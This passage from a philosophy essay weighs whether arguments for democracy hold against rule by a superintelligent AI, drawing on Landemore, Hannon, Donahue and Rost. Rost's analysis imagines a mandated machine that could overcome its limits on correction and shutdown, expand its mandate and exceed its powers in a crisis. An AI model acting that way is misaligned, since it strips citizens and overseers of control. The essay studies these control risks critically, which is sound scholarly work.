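They admit that treating this kind of uncertainty as unpredictability is crude. Newspapers may call health policy uncertain because nobody knows how Congress will vote, which has little to do with how hard it is to design a good health system.

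Even with a better index, the scheme would be awkward for a defender of democracy. Landemore and Sakai want power to shift towards experts as problems become more predictable. A machine that found patterns people missed would make more problems predictable, at least to itself. If health care became as predictable to it as monetary policy is to a central bank, their rule would transfer decisions about health care to the machine, and other areas might follow.

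### Consulting people and obeying them

People might still improve a machine's decisions, as φ2 improved T's. The most attractive way to use this reply is to keep citizens in charge and let the machine advise them. Landemore already gives human experts this advisory role. According to Equality by Lot's *Landemore* (2021), she answers the objection that a complex world needs specialists in her book *Open Democracy* by arguing that experts should advise the amateurs and that a diverse body of amateurs is competent in its own right.

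A Democracy Journal review of one of Landemore's books describes citizens' assemblies in which expertise is "on tap", not "on top". Landemore helped guide one in France, where 185 randomly selected citizens worked on end-of-life care policy. They needed medical knowledge, which a machine could supply, but they also had to decide what a dying person may ask of a doctor.

Under the theorem's assumptions, this arrangement loses nothing, because citizens would accept every better answer the machine proposed. When those assumptions fail, the safer choice depends on whether people's mistakes or the machine's aims are more dangerous.

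The team reply therefore does not show that the machine should rule, but it supports democracy less than it seems to. If one person can move T from b to c, there is reason to listen to that person, and to take suggestions from everybody if nobody knows who the person is. But that doesn't justify letting everybody vote on whether T should accept the suggestion, or giving all the votes equal weight.

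A defender could answer that people need some power before they will contribute. Landemore and Sakai mention joint committees in the Brussels parliaments, where 45 citizens chosen by lot sit with 15 elected members. They suspect that the citizens need these numbers to feel confident enough to argue with experts as equals. This is plausible, and it would justify giving citizens real influence. But it justifies their authority as a way to get good advice from them, and a better way of asking for that advice might replace it.

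It may also be hard to keep a very able adviser in an advisory role. Rost discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and in effect let it inform sentences but not determine them. Rost thinks judges can maintain that distinction because the gap in ability is modest, so they can still reach a view of their own. (Later research found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information.)

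Citizens who disagreed with a superintelligent adviser would usually be wrong, and after enough embarrassing mistakes they might approve whatever it proposed. The adviser would then be making the decisions, even though citizens still held the final vote.

### Betting democracy on its results

If the critic is right, democracy loses one argument in its favor. Jury theorems and arguments about scattered local knowledge would need separate answers. But anyone who defends democracy by its results takes the risk that something else will produce better ones.

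Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, calls this objection the "epistemic gamble". He separates two claims that epistemic democrats make. The normative claim is that democratic procedures are legitimate only if they tend to reach good decisions, and the descriptive claim is that they do. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second has a reason to become an epistocrat. Hannon cites Cristina Lafont's version of the worry, that epistemic democrats are essentially committed to epistocracy and only accidentally to democracy, since they would have to support a benevolent dictator who made better decisions.

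Hannon thinks the objection fails because valuing something for its results means being open to a better alternative. Epistemic democrats also have good reasons to care about results, because political decisions affect whether people can eat, educate their children and care for the sick. And a theory is not false because its conclusion is unwelcome. Hannon draws a comparison with Peter Singer's argument that well-off people must give away much of their wealth to relieve poverty. Most people dislike that conclusion, but to reject it they still have to find a mistake in the argument.

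He quotes Landemore making the same point more bluntly. She writes that her first answer would be "So what?" if the epistemic argument failed and that ended our commitment to democracy.

Hannon convincingly defends epistemic democrats' honesty, but the defence also means that Landemore must accept the result if a machine does better by her own standard. How much a machine threatens the normative claim depends on how good democratic decisions have to be. Estlund requires them to be better than random, and a superintelligence would not make an assembly's decisions any worse. Landemore's claim is comparative, so a better decider can defeat it even if democratic decisions get no worse.

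Hannon says epistemic democrats would switch only to an alternative that demonstrably did better. The philosopher Fabienne Peter, whose argument Hannon discusses, says such a demonstration would leave democracy with no role. Suppose a town must decide whether to build a bridge, and the only issue is whether it would be stable. If the town engineer knows it would be, the town can follow the engineer, which is not democratic, or insist on a vote, which it cannot defend as a way of finding the right answer.

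Hannon replies that people can judge a procedure reliable without knowing the right answer to every question. They can test it on questions whose answers are uncontroversial and assume that it works on others. In a well-known four-card logic puzzle, for example, about 15% of people find the answer alone, but up to 80% do after discussing it in groups. People can also ask whether a government avoids disasters such as famine and genocide, which almost everyone agrees are bad.

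People could test a machine in the same ways, and a superintelligence would presumably do very well. Hannon concedes that success in one field may not carry over to another. This concession matters more for a machine than for a discussion group, because M and S would solve the card puzzle equally easily. The case of Peter's bridge is also unusual because it raises only one issue. Most towns would argue about who should pay for the bridge and whose houses it would replace, and the engineer has no special authority on either question.

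Hannon ends by recommending that critics of epistemic democracy try a different argument, one that grants that democracy makes the best decisions and then shows that this still leaves out something essential. The same method works on machine rule: we can grant that the machine makes the best decisions and ask what would be missing.

### What a people does for itself

In discussing who should choose the values that AI systems follow, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides objections to epistocracy into two kinds. Instrumental objections concern consequences, for instance that rule by experts would increase inequality. Non-instrumental objections hold whatever the consequences, for instance that imposing values on people dominates them. If a machine always found the best answer by people's own values, the paper's instrumental objections would no longer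 apply, and a defender of democracy would need a non-instrumental one.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an artificial intelligence that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. He therefore grants the machine everything that Landemore denied to human experts. He then argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. One possible example is the objection that human experts tend to come from privileged families and may favour people like themselves. A machine belongs to no social class, although it could learn the prejudices of one.

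Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people as a whole enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country closes its debtors' prisons after decades of petitions, speeches and votes. Its people have done something good together. If a machine had ordered the same reform, the debtors would be just as free, but the achievement would not belong to the people as a whole. Individuals could still achieve things under the machine, such as nursing a sick parent or rescuing a stranger.

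Unlike Landemore's argument, this one doesn't get weaker as the machine gets better. It applies even to S.

However, a people can achieve something only if it might have failed, and its failures may harm other people. A debtor whom the machine would have released 20 years earlier could reasonably ask why the country's moral record was worth 20 years of her life. Donahue's objection gives democracy a value that people would have to weigh against the machine's better decisions. That value seems great enough to outweigh a slightly better tax system, but it is hard to believe that it outweighs preventing a famine.

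Donahue also thinks his objection shows how to use digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes. A natural reading is that people can still achieve something when they take advice, but not when they follow orders, much as a climber with a guide has still climbed the mountain but a passenger in a helicopter has not. Similarly, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* recommends treating collective judgements produced with AI as tools that help a society understand itself, and warns that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

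### Rulers with a different kind of mind

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Nobody had to state this assumption while all rulers were human. To see what depends on it, he imagines a superintelligence with authority over one specified area, such as checking whether states keep a treaty. Human institutions control everything else. They can override or dissolve the superintelligence, and its mandate expires unless they regularly renew it. Rost also assumes it tries to do its job, so his argument does not depend on a machine with aims like M's.

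He tests six requirements, first on an existing institution and then on this machine:

| Requirement | Existing institution | Problem with the machine | What a solution would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its performance | Technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | It could overcome the limits on it | Technical progress |
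| Freedom from domination | European Commission | Citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions | New political theory |
| Decisions at the lowest level that works | EU checks by national parliaments | Its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost calls four of these failures structural, meaning they would occur however people built the machine. Technical progress might fix the other two, which concern accountability and correction.

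His most original point is that the safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. These checks all rely on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If overseers cannot judge the machine's performance, they can't assess its explanations, tell whether it deserves a sanction or contest its decisions.

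Rost also explains how a limited mandate might grow. A legislature that saw the machine doing well in one area could reasonably give it another. In a crisis the machine might exceed its powers, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Policy areas also overlap, so a machine in charge of one would often have grounds to intervene in another. Citizens could authorise every step and still end up with far less power than they meant to keep. Landemore and Sakai's rule about predictable problems would add to the pressure to expand the mandate.

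The legitimacy problem depends on whether people cannot see the reasoning or could not understand it even if they saw it. Better tools might solve the first problem but not the second. Rost expects a superintelligence to pose the second problem, because it would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that people can follow.

That seems too strong. People can often check an answer they could never have found, as with Cole's factors, and S could lead them from a to d one improvement at a time. Rost himself suggests limiting such a machine to areas where people can assess its results. His argument is strongest for problems like pension policy, where people can check neither the reasoning nor the result.

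Someone who cares only about results might accept a ruler nobody understands, provided it governs well. Rost considers this the best case for machine rule, and replies that people would still need to know whether the machine governs well. They would have to choose measures of success, and the machine might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people value. If the machine does govern well, though, this reply shows only that citizens might have no good reason to believe so.

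The requirement of freedom from domination does apply to such a machine. Rost takes it from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if somebody else *could* interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. On this view, people with no effective control over a machine are unfree even if it is perfectly benevolent. Human institutions can remedy domination by replacing an official or narrowing a mandate. Rost doubts that such remedies would work when the power comes from the gap in ability itself.

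Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. He takes his requirements from democratic theory, so a ruler whom citizens cannot understand or contest was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions fare differently under the same requirements, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the one for accountability. This answers the objection only in part, because a test can separate good human institutions from bad ones and still be impossible for anything non-human to pass. His second reply is better, because it makes his reliance on democratic theory explicit and asks, for each failure, whether the machine or the theory is at fault.

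Rost thus gives democrats a reason to resist machine rule even if the machine is right more often than citizens are. This reason will not persuade somebody who thinks government exists only to produce good decisions. That person would ask why citizens' control should matter more than avoiding injustice. Estlund and Landemore asked the same question about equality.

Rost analyzes a single machine but suggests that several machines with different objectives might check one another. Diversity among the machines could also help citizens, because people who cannot judge either of two machines' reasoning can still notice when the machines' answers differ, and refuse to act until they have an explanation. Matching answers would be less reassuring, since language models often make the same mistakes.
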